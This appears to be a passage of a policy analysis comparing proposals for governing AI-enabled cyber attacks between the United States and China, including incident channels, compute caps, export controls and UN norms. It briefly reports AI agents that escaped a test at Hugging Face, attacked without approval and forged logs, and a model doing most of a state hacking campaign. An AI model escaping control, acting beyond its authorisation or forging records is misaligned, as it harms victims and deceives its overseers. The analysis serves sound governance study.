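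The two governments may not have the same kinds of incident in mind. Lonergan writes that China sees AI as a risk to the Communist Party's hold on power as well as to international security, and in its account of the September summit, China referred to preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI. An American official would probably expect the channel to carry news of a hacked power company. A Chinese official might also want to use it to report AI-generated political messages, which would revive the old dispute at the United Nations over information security.

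Governments also have reasons to say little when something goes wrong. An alert about an agent that escaped from a test would reveal to the rival that an unreleased model exists and roughly what it can do. Companies would worry about their competitors learning the same things. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on a short standard message that identifies the affected systems, the time, the internet addresses involved and whether the agents are still running, but leaves out details of the model.

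A channel for reporting accidents would also give dishonest governments an excuse. A state that ordered a break-in could say that an experimental agent had done it, and show the victim forged records. The victim could compare them with its own logs, but the agents at Hugging Face forged logs too. After a single incident, the victim might have no way to tell whether the excuse was true, though it would become less believable each time, especially if the "accidents" kept happening at ports and power stations.

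The channel could still help. A quick warning lets the victim shut out the intruders even if it doesn't believe the explanation, and a government that warns its rival before being accused gives some evidence of good faith. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. China declined the Pentagon's call during the 2023 balloon dispute, so regular tests of the channel might matter more than its exact rules.

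### Rules on how armed forces use AI

The commitment that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting limits behaviour. In his words, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Governments could disagree about which operations are major and how much a human must do. The commitment may not cover most hacking, since intelligence agencies and their contractors carry out many cyber operations, and few governments would call stealing passwords a major military operation.

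A heavily automated attack could also comply with the rule. In the 2025 campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state group, Claude did most of the work, but people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Nobody approved the attack at Hugging Face, but the rule would not have applied because the attack was not a military operation.

Each government would have to take the other's word that it was complying. A victim's logs show what an intruder did, but not whether an officer approved it first. The developer's records might show this if the attacker used a hosted model, but armed forces will probably run their most sensitive systems on their own computers. The best reason to expect compliance is that commanders usually want to keep control of major operations. That motive is weaker in cyber defence, where an agent that waits for approval may respond too late.

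In September 2026 a group of American and Chinese experts proposed safeguards for military AI. Experts can discuss details that officials avoid, and their governments can later adopt the results without having negotiated in public. But the group's safeguards are also rules on how AI is used, so a government that adopted them would have the same trouble showing that it was following them.

### Limits on development

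The most far-reaching proposal is a 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone whose chips had more computing power in total than 16 H100s would have to keep them at a declared, monitored site.

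The two limits work together. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip, an undeclared cluster of 16 would need

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

or about five years to reach the banned level. A cheat in a hurry would need more chips. To finish in 100 days it would need about 290, which inspectors would have a better chance of finding, though a group that size could still fit in an ordinary server room.

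This protection would shrink if training methods kept improving. If they became three times more efficient each year, after three years a run would need a twenty-seventh of the computing for the same result. The hidden cluster of 16 chips could then produce a model as capable as today's 10²⁴ FLOP run in a little over two months. The draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify.

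The research ban would be much harder to check than the limits on chips. Inspectors could track hardware, visit sites and examine how chips are used, but a researcher can work out a better training method on paper and remember it. Governments would have to rely largely on interviews, whistleblowers and spies to find forbidden research. The draft has strong rules for hardware, but its research ban has much the same problem as the 100-exploit treaty.

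The draft treaty would also do little about the hacking that AI can already do. It is meant to stop more capable systems from being built while leaving today's applications available. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, which completed AISI's simulated network attack, could keep using it. Attackers could also get better results from an old model by giving it better tools or more time. The treaty may still be valuable, because it would limit how much worse AI-enabled attacks could get.

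MIRI concedes that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. Trump's position in Shenzhen supports that judgement. Xi was warmer about cooperation on safety, but Xinhua does not report that he offered to cap training. Dodge and Hochberg, who reject counting and capping chips, would presumably oppose the draft.

### Controls on transfer

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and one of its aims was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

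Chinese licensing officials would check compliance using applications and company records. Other governments would have no role in these checks, because this is a national rule and China has not promised any of them that it will enforce it. The United States controls exports in the same way. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, it tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, AsiaOne reports.

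For cyber attacks, the gaps in the Chinese draft matter more than the list. The controls would not apply to foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface. They would also exempt technology already released as open source, and new open-source exports would get simpler licences. Hackers mostly get their models by using a hosted service or downloading the weights, so the draft is better suited to keeping valuable technology in China than to keeping hacking tools from attackers.

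Licensing could still help with a later agreement, because it gives China a record of who exports its most capable systems and a legal way to stop them. If the two governments ever agreed to keep certain models from third countries, each would already have officials who could enforce the agreement at home. Neither could see whether the other was enforcing it, however. Bessent's claim that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead also suggests that such cooperation is unlikely soon.

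### Common principles and existing norms

Britain is seeking a broader and looser agreement. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

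The Compact could help with AI-enabled attacks mainly through disclosure. If every member required its AI companies to report serious incidents, a country like Australia would be more likely to learn promptly that an American model had entered its systems. "Independent checks" could mean anything from a company hiring an auditor to international inspectors visiting a laboratory. Only international inspections would tell governments much about a rival's secret projects. Principles addressed mainly to companies also might not cover military models at all.

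Britain can expect interest from governments that have no leading AI companies and would gain information while disclosing little. American support is less likely. In September the United States urged G20 members to take a hands-off approach to regulating AI, according to The Jerusalem Post. Xi's language about human control is close to Burnham's, so China may find the principles easy to accept, but that would be little evidence that it would also accept the checks.

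In September 2026, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, examined extending existing cyber norms to military AI. Under the UN's 11 voluntary norms, states should not damage critical infrastructure or knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. The norm on territory would fit a case like Hugging Face fairly well if it were applied to AI agents, because a victim abroad could ask the host country to stop the agents without first proving that anyone had ordered the attack.

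Victims, security companies and AI developers would supply the evidence, as they do for other cyber attacks, but they would still miss hidden access that nobody had used yet. Governments could build on the norms, which all UN members have endorsed, but the forum that now discusses them decides by consensus. Russia and China would probably renew their demand for a binding treaty, and the United States would probably repeat its argument that states should first keep the promises they have made.

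| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would check, and how | What they would miss | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Nothing | The country receiving the alert, from its own logs and any records the sender shares | Incidents the other side keeps quiet about | Agreed, but no details published |
| Laboratories that "police themselves" | Misuse of hosted models | Developers, from customers' accounts and instructions | Open-weight models and hackers whom a government protects | Floated by the United States |
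| Humans involved in military AI decisions | Fully automated major operations | Each government checks itself | Almost any breach | Both presidents, according to Bessent |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and some research | Inspectors and intelligence agencies, by tracking chips and monitoring sites | Small hidden clusters, secret research and existing models | MIRI, with no government known to back it |
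| China's draft export controls | Overseas deployment of listed technologies | Chinese officials, from licence applications | Online access and published weights | China alone |
| Manchester Compact | Not yet defined | Undefined "independent checks" | Probably military and secret projects | Britain, with the United States wary of regulation |
| UN cyber norms applied to military AI | Damage to critical infrastructure and some other harmful acts | Victims and security companies, from traces of attacks | Hidden access before an attack | Existing norms widely accepted, the extension still an idea |

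Only the UN norms directly forbid damaging attacks on another country's power grid, and they apply whether a person or an AI agent carries out the attack. A separate ban on AI-enabled attacks would be harder to apply because the victim would have to prove both who the attacker was and that they used AI. An accused government could admit to the attack but deny breaking the ban by claiming that its own officers had typed the commands.
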